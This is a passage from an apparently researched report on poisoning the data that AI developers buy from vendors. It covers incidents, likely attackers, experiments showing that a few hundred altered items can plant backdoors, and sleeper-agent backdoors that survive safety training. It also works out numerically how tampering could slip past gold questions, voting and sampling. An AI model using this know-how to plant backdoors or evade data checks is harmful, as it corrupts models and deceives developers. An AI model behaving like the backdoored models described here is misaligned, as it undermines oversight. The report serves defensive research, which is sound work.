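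The ByteDance intern worked inside the company and interfered with training itself, whereas a vendor's contractor can submit a bad answer but cannot touch the machines that train the model. Interference with training can also cause failures that engineers notice within days, while a false rating has no visible effect when it arrives. ByteDance could therefore investigate a fault it knew it had, but it spoke publicly only after rumours had spread, about two months after dismissing the intern.

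### What the lack of confirmed cases shows

None of these cases is a confirmed attempt to change a model by altering data that its developer had bought.

| Case | Was the data bought or licensed? | Did anyone alter it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow protest, 2024 | Yes | Yes, as a protest | Confirmed by the platform |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | No, interference with training | Not the issue | Confirmed by the developer |
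| Pliny and DeepSeek, 2025 | No, crawled | Yes, according to Pliny | Claimed |
| Mercor breach, 2026 | Yes, where vendor work was stored | Not reported | Theft confirmed |
| Cox's contractor, 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to the contractor | Claimed |

The people who argue most strongly that the danger is real don't cite a confirmed backdoor in purchased data either, though they would have had every reason to. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular cue. Banerjee and Aarne rely on Pliny, Hershkovitz's four examples do not involve a data vendor, and Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that an attacker could bribe contractors without naming anyone who has done so.

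A buyer who found deliberate tampering would have little reason to announce it. The announcement would alarm the buyer's own customers, invite lawsuits and show other attackers what had worked. It might also start a dispute with a vendor the buyer still needed. Theft is more likely to become public, because thieves publicise it and a company that loses personal information usually has to tell the people concerned. Lapsus$, for example, published samples to put pressure on Mercor. But even theft comes to light slowly. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, yet a week later Hartman was recording the first confirmed disclosure.

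Suppose buyers notice one tampered delivery in ten and make public one in ten of those they notice. Each case then has a 1 per cent chance of becoming known. The chance of hearing about no cases would be 90 per cent if ten deliveries had been tampered with, 37 per cent if 100 had, and 5 per cent if 300 had. On these invented rates, the absence of publicly known cases is good evidence against hundreds of tampered deliveries but almost no evidence against ten.

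The rates would differ with the kind of tampering. If a popular chatbot suddenly began recommending an unknown shop in every product summary, users would post screenshots within hours, and the company could not keep it quiet. The lack of public reports like this suggests that obvious, broad tampering is rare or gets caught before release. It is much weaker evidence about changes confined to one narrow subject, or backdoors whose cue only the attacker knows.

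### Who would want to do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers of an advanced AI system's integrity. States have the money and skill, and they have sabotaged important technology before, including nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Their main constraint is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught.

Insiders come next, and Banerjee and Aarne rate them as moderately likely to try. These are employees with legitimate access who have a grievance or a cause, or whom a foreign service has recruited. Banerjee and Aarne give terrorist groups the same rating, but expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets. They also list AI agents with goals of their own, though they thought existing models probably lacked the ability.

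They leave out criminals seeking profit, because stealing model weights or demanding a ransom pays better for less work. They consider one exception, in which an attacker buys shares, biases the models that investors consult in favour of those shares, and sells when the price rises. They judge this scheme too uncertain and too visible to market regulators to be worth the effort.

Criminals' behaviour in 2026 fits this judgement. Mercor's attackers sought money for stolen files and apparently preferred this to altering the company's data, which they may have been able to do. Fireworks said that its attackers wanted to sell access to AI models. Within hours of the October LiteLLM release, the thieves were testing which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use.

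For purchased data, though, the ranking of criminals seems too low if it includes people with something to sell. The merchants whom Reddit moderators accuse of planting posts about peptides already want chatbots to promote their products. In a couple of weeks, one contractor could write as many altered examples as Chaudhari and colleagues used, which takes far less technical effort than Banerjee and Aarne assume. The benefit would still be doubtful, because the seller would have to wait months for a model that might never be trained on those examples, and buying an ordinary advertisement is simpler.

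A gang that had copied a vendor's files could extort a developer without altering anything, by showing it a few of the files and claiming to have changed others. The developer would find the claim hard to disprove without old copies and reliable logs. No gang is reported to have tried this, but it would suit extortion gangs, which already rely on threats.

The case for ranking states as the leading threat is also weaker here than for AI systems generally. A state that breaks into a vendor can benefit at once by copying customers' methods, whereas altering ratings brings an uncertain benefit much later and may expose the break-in. Banerjee and Aarne concede a similar point about attacks meant only to make a model worse, which they think are unlikely for now but expect to become more likely as AI becomes central to weapons. However, placing a worker with a vendor is cheap and easy to deny,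 and North Korea already has people working remotely under false names.

Disaffected workers rank higher than either if the ranking is by frequency. The only person known to have claimed sabotage of a vendor's data was a disaffected worker, and the Stack Overflow protesters had a similar motive. The law probably deters such workers less than it deters the employees Banerjee and Aarne have in mind. They note that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but no court seems to have decided whether it covers people who corrupt a model through access they were authorised to have. A contractor who deliberately picks worse answers is an authorised person doing assigned work badly, and may live in another country.

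Discontented raters are probably the most common saboteurs and do the least harm, since each acts alone and without a particular result in mind. A state or a company with something to sell could do more harm by directing several contractors to make the same narrow change.

### What would settle it

Incident reports would be the most direct evidence. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre within the US Department of Homeland Security where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats. The centre could warn one developer about a contractor that another had caught tampering with data. But if taking part were voluntary and the reports confidential, outsiders would know no more than they do now.

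A reporting duty would be more useful if it covered access as well as proven harm. The notices that Mercor and Uber sent concern personal information. The duty could also require vendors to tell customers when an intruder held an account that could change their data, for how long, and what a comparison with backups showed. For the Mercor breach, this would mean a short statement covering 24 to 30 March. Vendors should also have to report checks that found nothing, since ten cases of tampering in 50 investigations would suggest a much more common problem than ten in 5,000.

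Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant known malicious examples in their own data to see whether their filters catch them. A buyer could test its vendors the same way, with the agreement of a few of the vendors' managers. The buyer would pay some contractors to submit altered work, keep a sealed list of the changes, and remove the altered work before training. This would show how much of it gets past the vendors' reviewers and the buyer's own inspection.

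Such a test would also help a buyer interpret a clean inspection record. Suppose a buyer plants altered work in 60 deliveries and its inspectors, who don't know which ones, catch 45. They then inspect 200 ordinary deliveries and find no tampering. The buyer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of its deliveries contain tampering of that kind. If the inspectors had caught only 3 of the 60, the same clean record would be compatible with tampering in nearly 30 per cent of deliveries.

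Planted samples test only for alterations that the buyer has thought of, and they do not test hiring, because the contractors who submit them already have jobs. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend government-organised exercises in which private security firms try to poison the leading developers' models. A firm could start by applying to a vendor under an invented identity. It would then have to pass the interview, get onto the right project and submit work that survived review. The exercise would record where each attempt failed.

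## How much altered data it takes to change a model

Nobody has confirmed a deliberate attempt to change a model through bought data, but researchers can alter data themselves and train models on it to estimate what such an attempt would achieve. Their experiments cover each stage at which developers use purchased data. They also address whether an attacker must alter a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples, a question left open by Chaudhari and colleagues' 25 altered product-review summaries. If a fixed number is enough, a larger training set is no harder to poison, and the altered examples are harder to find in it.

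### Pretraining and licensed archives

The best evidence that it takes a fixed number of altered documents to change a model, whatever its size, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, as is normal, and the largest got 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 20 times the usual amount for the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the text, each written to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular cue.

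The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The researchers tested for it by adding the cue to 300 ordinary passages and scoring how far each model's continuation departed from normal text. A rise of 50 on their scale means visibly garbled text, and the backdoored models' scores rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for those models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

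Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Another reason is probably that no honest document contains the attacker's cue, so none contradicts what the altered documents teach. An attacker who wanted a model to describe a company favorably would have to compete with all the honest articles about it, which grow in number with the dataset. A fixed number of altered documents may therefore be enough for a backdoor but not for a general bias.

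The behaviour in the main experiment was also very narrow. Gibberish is about the simplest thing a model can learn to produce, and an attacker would gain little from it except disruption. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They also taught Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German, and the result again depended on the number of altered documents. They did not test whether a more complicated behaviour needs more altered documents.

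In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built models that operate a computer by typing commands, and planted a more harmful backdoor, which made the model download and run an attacker's program. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main test, they altered 0.1 per cent of that text, equivalent to about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

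The cue triggered the backdoor in the 4-billion-weight model in 92.7 per cent of test requests when it was a kind of file path that users might type anyway, and in 10.5 per cent when it was a string of rare symbols that an attacker would have to plant. These figures overstate how often a single try would succeed, because the researchers gave the model 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any one worked. A score of 92.7 per cent is compatible with a single-try success rate as low as 8 per cent. The backdoor still worked some of the time when the researchers cut the share of altered data to 0.0005 per cent, or roughly 300 documents.

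An editor who spent five minutes on each could alter 250 old articles in a licensed archive in under three working days. In an archive of a million articles, that would be one in 4,000. A few forum users could also write that many comments. The 34 covert accounts in the Zurich experiment on Reddit posted about 50 comments each, so five of them would have written about 250. Comments are shorter than the altered documents in these experiments, though, so more of them might be necessary.

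The buyer's filters would remove some of the altered text. If they were as strict as the ones Graf and colleagues ran on planted web comments, about one document in 18 would get through, and the editor would have to alter about 4,500 articles, more than nine weeks' work. Matching the main test by Hu and colleagues would take 60,000 altered articles even with no filter. Only someone who could change the whole export at once is likely to manage that.

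### Examples written by contractors

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many altered ones the backdoor needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

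success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

where *n* is the number of examples in the set and *k* is the number altered. As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at 86 per cent. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 altered examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data would have given a different formula, so the numbers are rough, but the near-indifference to *n* also shows in the raw results.

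Researchers also ran the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. A cue that switched the model into German worked more than 80 per cent of the time once there were between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the set. At the highest rate 20 altered examples were enough, and at the lowest 90 were needed. A contractor would not know which rate the developer had chosen.

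*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar count for models of up to 8 billion weights. Its fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Altering 2 per cent of the refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough for the cue to work more than 90 per cent of the time.

If each contractor writes 25 examples, two to four contractors could produce 50 to 90 altered ones. Two to four would still be enough in a set of 100,000 examples written by 4,000 contractors. If the attacker instead had to match Chaudhari and colleagues' share of 0.25 per cent, altering that set would take ten contractors.

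In these fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues included one honest refusal of a harmful request for every altered example, and all the other examples concerned harmless subjects. The results therefore show that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but not what happens when hundreds of honest contractors write about the same subject as the attacker. Souly and colleagues also note that few people have studied how feasible it would be to infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

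### Preference data

Ratings influence a model less directly than written examples do. In the traditional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses raters' choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the chatbot to get high scores. Altered ratings therefore affect the chatbot only through the reward model, and the share needed to corrupt the reward model may not be enough to change the chatbot.

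In 2023 Rando and Tramèr showed that tampering with feedback data could change a chatbot's behaviour. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that their altered data made the reward model favour harmful answers whenever a certain word was present, and that the chatbot then gave such answers when the word appeared. In 2024 Fu and colleagues published PoisonBench, a set of tests for attacks of this kind. It also covered direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without using a reward model. According to Souly and colleagues, neither team tested how the result changed with the mixture of clean and altered data.

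The most detailed recent measurements concern only the reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of about 102,000 safety comparisons. They reversed either randomly chosen comparisons or the ones that contributed most to safety, which they identified by examining the inner workings of a reward model trained on the intact data. They then trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights and scored them on a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

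| Comparisons reversed | 1B model, chosen | 1B model, random | 3B model, chosen | 3B model, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% (about 510) | 83.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| 1% (about 1,020) | 79.7 | 91.9 | 84.2 | 94.5 |
| 2.5% (about 2,550) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 82.2 | 93.9 |
| 5% (about 5,100) | 71.8 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

The table shows safety scores. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed when the researchers chose which comparisons to reverse, so a general quality test would not have revealed the problem.

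Someone with the whole file could damage a model's safety more than a rater could, because they could choose the most influential pairs to reverse. Suppose 100 raters judge about 1,000 pairs each, and five of them reverse every answer they give. This amounts to reversing 5 per cent of the pairs at random, which changes the safety scores by no more than about a point. Conversation scores fall by about five points, but that is not the harm a saboteur would choose. The 510 most influential pairs would be scattered across all 100 raters, about five pairs each, and no rater would know which ones they were. Someone at the vendor who could edit the export file and had trained a reward model on it could reverse all 510, though far fewer people would have that access.

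Shi and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward model. Guo and colleagues compared complete training methods and found RLHF the hardest to backdoor. Even when they altered both the feedback and the prompts, the signal was too weak to change the chatbot much.

Theory also suggests that preference data is harder to poison in large amounts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to reverse under DPO to give the model a chosen behaviour. The lower bound is

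*F* ≥ (*G* − *ε*) / 2*β*

where *F* is the number of reversed labels and *G* is the combined force with which the honest comparisons push the model away from the attacker's target. *ε* is the amount of that force the attacker can leave in place, and *β* is a training setting. The reasoning is that each reversal changes the total force by a fixed amount, never more than 2*β*, so the attacker needs at least enough reversals to cancel the rest. *G* is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the number of reversals required.

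*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of reversing old ones. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of comparisons the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Both proofs assume a model that scores answers by adding up weighted features, which is far simpler than a chatbot.

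These proofs are compatible with the fixed number of 250 because they concern a different goal. The attacker in the proofs wants to change the model's general behavior, and honest comparisons counteract that change. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only after a cue that honest raters never see, so their comparisons don't counteract it. A vendor's ordinary raters have little chance of planting a backdoor because they judge answers to questions that somebody else wrote. Contractors who also write the questions could put a cue in them.

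### Automatically graded tasks

Guo and colleagues showed that an attacker can corrupt a training environment, where no person rates the answers, by altering the tasks and leaving the grader alone. To plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests, they mixed 200 altered tasks into each of three sets, which held 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science problems and 10,000 coding problems. The altered tasks made up about 2 per cent of each set.

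The tests covered five models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. With the cue present, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60 to 76 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 9 to 25 per cent for the same models before training. The cue itself caused some of this increase. On three public sets of harmful requests, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model complied with 2 to 23 per cent before training. Adding the cue raised this to between 18 and 31 per cent, and training on the altered tasks raised it further, to between 59 and 72 per cent. The models trained on altered tasks improved at mathematics as much as models trained on clean tasks did.

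Once again the number of altered tasks mattered more than their share. In one comparison, it took 200 altered tasks to plant a backdoor as effective as one planted with about 50 altered written examples in supervised fine-tuning. But the effect of the tasks spread further. On kinds of misbehaviour that the altered data did not cover, a small Qwen model backdoored through tasks complied 82 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the same model backdoored through 200 written examples.

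Suppose a vendor has 40 people writing 10,000 coding tasks, or 250 each. One of them could write all 200 altered tasks. But a reviewer who read the tasks would have a good chance of noticing them, because Guo and colleagues used a long set of instructions as the cue, which they concede is easier to detect than a short phrase. They also say the method works only for making a model comply with harmful requests and is impractical for tasks such as classification.

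### How much one supplier weighs

A post-training set is tiny compared with a pretraining set, so each contributor can supply a much larger share of it. A publisher that licensed a million articles of 1,000 tokens each would supply about 0.4 per cent of the training text for the largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A contractor who wrote 25 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples would supply 0.25 per cent of that set, which is more than half the publisher's share of the pretraining text.

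Dataset size matters most for changes that depend on the share of data altered, such as a general bias. An attacker would have to supply 650 million tokens to control 0.25 per cent of the largest pretraining set, but could control the same share of the fine-tuning set by working as a single contractor. A larger set gives the buyer hardly any protection against a backdoor at either stage.

The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the altered examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. Altered examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but they did little if the rate fell towards the end of training. A developer who lowers the learning rate in this way can therefore reduce the influence of whichever supplier's data comes last, perhaps without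 intending to.

### Whether the change survives later training

Purchased data rarely goes into the last step of training, so the more useful measure is how much of its effect remains in the finished model. Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known result, the "sleeper agents" experiment, in 2024. They trained a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, then put it through standard safety training. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden notes before answering.

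Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a well-established backdoor, not whether a few altered documents from a supplier could establish one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that in the same year, when they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of up to 7 billion weights. Later experiments have had mixed results.

| Experiment | Where the backdoor was planted | Largest model | Clean training afterwards | What was left |
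|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2024 | Fine-tuning | A Claude model | Examples, human feedback, adversarial training | Most of it, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 7 billion weights | Examples, then preferences | Gibberish survived, harmful compliance mostly did not |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining | 6.9 billion | 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour | Almost nothing |
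| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026 | Fine-tuning | 8 billion | Preferences | The cue no longer had an effect |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Pretraining | 4 billion | Examples, preferences, reinforcement learning | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the cue |

Model size alone does not explain the pattern, since the backdoor survived in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model and vanished from larger ones. The content of the later training may explain more. Souly and colleagues taught their model to answer in German, then trained it on German questions with English answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* planted compliance with harmful requests, then followed it with preference data about harmlessness. In both cases, the clean training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had changed. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's goal could do this only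 by luck, although most developers train heavily against complying with harmful requests anyway.

Hu and colleagues' clean training taught their models to use a command line and to be safe in conversation, but none of it covered the situation the attacker had chosen. The backdoor's success rate hardly changed, at 92.0 per cent after worked examples, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. The researchers think clean training may teach a model how to use its tools without correcting a false fact it has learned about when to use them. This possibility is worrying for licensed archives, because the backdoor worked better when the altered documents stated the false fact in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations with a chatbot.

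Hu and colleagues assumed that developers keep post-training data private and that it is usually safe. Developers who buy it from vendors cannot assume this. A compromised vendor that supplied both the fine-tuning examples and the later preference data could plant a backdoor and also influence the training that would otherwise remove it. Buying the two from different vendors would be a cheap precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

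### Tests on a full production pipeline

Like the models in Chaudhari and colleagues' study, most of these have no more than 14 billion weights. The exceptions are GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude model, and in both the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished or nearly finished model. The effect of model size also varied between experiments. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became much stronger with size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues found no difference between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Guo and colleagues' backdoor weakened slightly in larger Qwen models, from 74 per cent at 3 billion weights to 64 per cent at 14 billion on the mathematics tasks. Because these results conflict, nobody can say with confidence what 250 documents would do to a frontier model.

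A developer could measure how much altered data it takes to change its model by altering its own data before a real training run, using its usual filters, vendors and order of training. It would plant harmless behaviours, such as a change of language after an invented word, in different amounts at each stage. If each behaviour had its own cue, one run could test dozens of them, some with 50 altered examples and others with 5,000, so the developer wouldn't have to repeat an expensive run for each amount. It should also plant a few biases that have no cue, since the theory predicts that those depend on the share of altered data. Testing the model on a few cues that appear nowhere in the data would show how often it behaves oddly by chance.

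The developer would test the model after every stage. It would have to remove the planted behaviours before release or run the experiment on a model it did not intend to sell. An outside body could help design the test and check the results. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic worked together on the experiments with 250 documents, so this kind of cooperation is possible.

The results would help buyers decide where to focus their checks. If a few hundred altered documents still had an effect after a full commercial training pipeline, a single editor at a publisher would be a serious threat, and buyers would have to check archives much more closely. If only alterations to data used in the last stages of training had a lasting effect, buyers could concentrate on the vendors who supply ratings and tasks.

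## Whether buyers can detect altered data, before or after training

A buyer can search a delivery for altered items, or train a model on it and test how the model behaves. Most checks on deliveries target fraud and careless work, so they are likely to miss a skilful alteration.

### Checking raters

A gold question is a test item with a known answer, hidden among a contractor's ordinary tasks. Suppose each rater must get 16 of 20 gold questions right, and each question has two possible answers. Someone who clicks at random will pass less than 1 per cent of the time, and someone who always picks the worse answer will score zero. A careful rater who gets 95 per cent right will almost always pass.

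A rater who cheats on one subject in 20 would miss about one of 20 gold questions, which is as good a score as careful raters get. Gold questions also need answers that nobody disputes, so they tend to be easy, and a contractor who secretly asks a chatbot will usually pass. They can't test judgement on points where honest people differ, which is much of what developers pay for.

Buyers can also have several people rate each item and keep the majority's choice. Suppose 5 per cent of the raters collude, and the rating tool assigns three raters to each item at random. The colluders decide an item when they hold at least two of its three places, and the chance of that is

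3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

In a set of 100,000 comparisons, they would flip about 725, compared with 5,000 if one person rated each item and about 116 if five people did.

These figures assume that the honest raters all agree. If only 70 per cent of honest raters prefer the better answer, the colluders often need just one honest vote to win. The majority of three would then choose the worse answer on 21.6 per cent of items without colluders and 26.1 per cent with them. That is a difference of about 4.5 per cent of items, six times as many as when honest raters agree. Voting therefore protects best on clear-cut questions, where a buyer could also have used gold questions.

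Reversing 0.7 per cent of comparisons at random would probably do little harm, since Shi and colleagues' reward models lost hardly any safety when 5 per cent were reversed at random. Colluders could do more harm on a narrow subject with few qualified raters. If ten people can rate questions on one branch of tax law and two of them collude, those two will be assigned together to about 7 per cent of the items.

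Voting does leave a useful record. The two tax raters would keep agreeing with each other and disagreeing with the other eight, and a few dozen items might be enough to show this pattern. The buyer can see it only if the delivery includes every vote and a code for each rater, not just the winning answer.

None of this protects written content, because each written example has one author. A buyer could pay three people to answer the same question, but it would still train on text that one of them wrote.

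### Checking written work

Another contractor usually checks written answers by reading them. Reviewers come through the same hiring process as writers, so an attacker who can place writers can also place reviewers. At ten minutes each, reading 100,000 example answers would take about 16,700 hours and cost $750,000 at the $45 an hour that Mercor advertised to Katya. That gives vendors a strong reason to let reviewers skim, and even a careful reviewer usually sees a contractor's texts one at a time.

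Buyers can run statistical outlier tests on a contractor's whole output. If 30 per cent of the children's poems in a delivery are set in the United States, and one contractor sets all 25 of theirs there, the chance of an honest writer doing that by luck is less than one in a trillion. The test would work only if someone had recorded where each poem is set, or if software measured hundreds of features of every text in the hope that one would matter. It would also flag innocent people, such as a Texan who likes to write about Texas.

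Outlier tests on single items are less promising, since the altered answers that Chaudhari and colleagues used looked more ordinary than the honest ones.

Shi and colleagues tried a more direct method for preference data. They trained a reward model on safety comparisons and looked inside it for features connected with safety, keeping 32 out of 16,384. They then ranked every comparison by how much safer the preferred answer appeared on those features, discarded the lowest-ranked ones and trained new reward models on the rest, which scored better on safety. A comparison that somebody had reversed should rank near the bottom, because its "preferred" answer would be the less safe one.

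A buyer who suspects a delivery could copy this, but would first have to find a trustworthy reward model, because Shi and colleagues built the ranking from one trained on intact data. The ranking also finds only reversals that affect safety, so it would miss a rater who was quietly favouring one company's products.

### How many items to check

Few buyers will read everything, so they judge a delivery by a random part of it, a practice called acceptance sampling. Suppose a delivery has *N* items, of which *k* are altered. The buyer checks *n* of them, and an inspector who meets an altered item recognises it with probability *r*. Each check then has a chance of *rk*/*N* of exposing the tampering, and the chance that at least one check does so is about

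*P* ≈ 1 − exp(−*nrk*/*N*)

Acceptance sampling works well for detecting fraud. If 8 per cent of the items were done carelessly, a sample of 100 will contain about eight of them. Tampered items are much rarer. The table assumes 250 altered items because that many documents were enough to backdoor a model in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| Items delivered | Items altered | Items checked | Chance of a catch if inspectors recognise every altered item | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
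|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 10 million | 250 | 10,000 | 22% | 2.5% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered item, the buyer of the smaller set would have to check about 1,200 items if inspectors recognise every altered one, and about 12,000 if they recognise one in ten. The buyer of the larger set would have to check 120,000 and 1.2 million respectively. At five minutes an item, checking 1.2 million would take 50 people a year. Banerjee and Aarne expect inspection by sampling to become even harder as training sets grow.

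The formula also shows that reading every example can be worth the money when the set is small. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 25 examples in a set of 10,000. Reading that whole set at ten minutes an example would cost about $75,000, and inspectors who recognised only one altered example in ten would still have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. Post-training sets are often small enough for a buyer to read in full, but a licensed archive is not.

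It is harder to tell that somebody altered an item than to tell that it is wrong. Suppose a buyer hides 1,000 gold questions among 102,000 comparisons, and someone at the vendor reverses 510 of the answers before delivery. About five of the reversed answers will belong to gold questions. But if honest raters miss 5 per cent of gold questions, the buyer expects about 50 wrong answers anyway. Chance commonly moves that total by seven in either direction, so 55 wrong answers would give the buyer no reason to investigate.

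### Graders that read everything

An automatic grader, usually another AI model that scores each item, can check the whole delivery. In that case *n* equals *N*, and the chance of catching at least one altered item becomes 1 − exp(−*rk*), whatever the size of the set. A grader that recognised 1 per cent of altered items would have a 92 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 250 altered items in a set of 10 million.

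False alarms cancel most of this advantage. If the grader also flags one honest item in 1,000, it will return about 10,000 honest items along with two or three altered ones. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need about 20 weeks of full-time work to read them all, and would still have to recognise the altered ones. A grader helps only to the extent that it flags altered items more often than honest ones. The AI grader that Chaudhari and colleagues tested gave both groups the same low scores, so its flags would not have helped a buyer find the altered items.

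Automatic graders detect altered data better when the buyer can write an exact rule, such as a ban on recommending other products in review summaries, but to write that rule the buyer has to guess the kind of alteration in advance.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these checks depend on an altered item containing something to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which it doesn't. In what they called subliminal learning, a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

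In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat an experiment in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although neither the teacher's instruction nor the word "cat" appeared in its training examples. A buyer who inspected those examples would have seen only lists of numbers.

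Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the effect fails between unrelated models. When researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, there was almost no effect. One explanation is that a teacher and student built from the same original model share accidental links between, for instance, certain numbers and certain animals, so a student that learns to produce the teacher's numbers also shifts towards the teacher's animal.

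Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text before the question. One Qwen student named wolves in about 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50 per cent when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training examples, but in only 13 per cent when the test had no instructions. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the training method and an unstable way of passing on behaviour.

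That conclusion is reassuring for developers who train all the weights, but it is less certain for everyone else, because the most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there.

Subliminal learning matters for outsourced data because vendors now generate much of it with models. The risk is greatest when the vendor's generator and the buyer's model come from the same family, which could easily happen if a developer asked a vendor to use the developer's own model. A generator with an odd trait could then pass it on by accident. Contractors on OpenAI projects who secretly use ChatGPT may also be training OpenAI's models on output from a closely related model. Any trait passed on this way would presumably be one of ChatGPT's ordinary habits, such as flattery.

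Inspection cannot deal with this transfer, but a buyer can ask the vendor which model generated the data and insist on one from a different family than the buyer's own model. That should stop accidental transfer. It is not a complete defence against a deliberate attack, since Draganov and colleagues showed that altered data can change a model even after all 11 of the data checks they tried.

### The case for testing the trained model

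These results support the view that buyers should check the trained model as well as the supplier, and put much of their effort into checking the model. This view doesn't depend on which side is right in the dispute over contractors, fraud and known suppliers.

The strongest argument for testing the trained model instead of the data is that the buyer has only one object to search. A delivery may hold 10 million items, 250 of them altered, and each altered item may look harmless. If the alterations matter, they must have changed how the model behaves. Testing the model also covers every route by which data can be altered. An editor's change to an archive, a contractor's biased examples and a reversed line in an export file can affect the model only through its weights, which the buyer can examine without trusting anybody's records.

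A buyer who trains its own model on purchased data can, in theory, detect a backdoor planted through that data. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the model must be able to learn the backdoor's cue from examples, so an investigator with the weights could in principle learn it too. This doesn't hold when someone else trains the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, shows that for a large class of networks, whoever runs the training can hide a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with all of the weights. The theory doesn't settle whether a buyer's search for backdoors would be practical.

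### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years on this question in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from others and cannot see the training data. Searching datasets for poisoned examples was outside the programme's initial scope.

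TrojAI ran as a series of contests. NIST and other testers trained sets of models, some with backdoors and some without, and kept the test sets secret. Research teams submitted software to identify which models were backdoored. The early rounds used image classifiers, and the later ones included language models.

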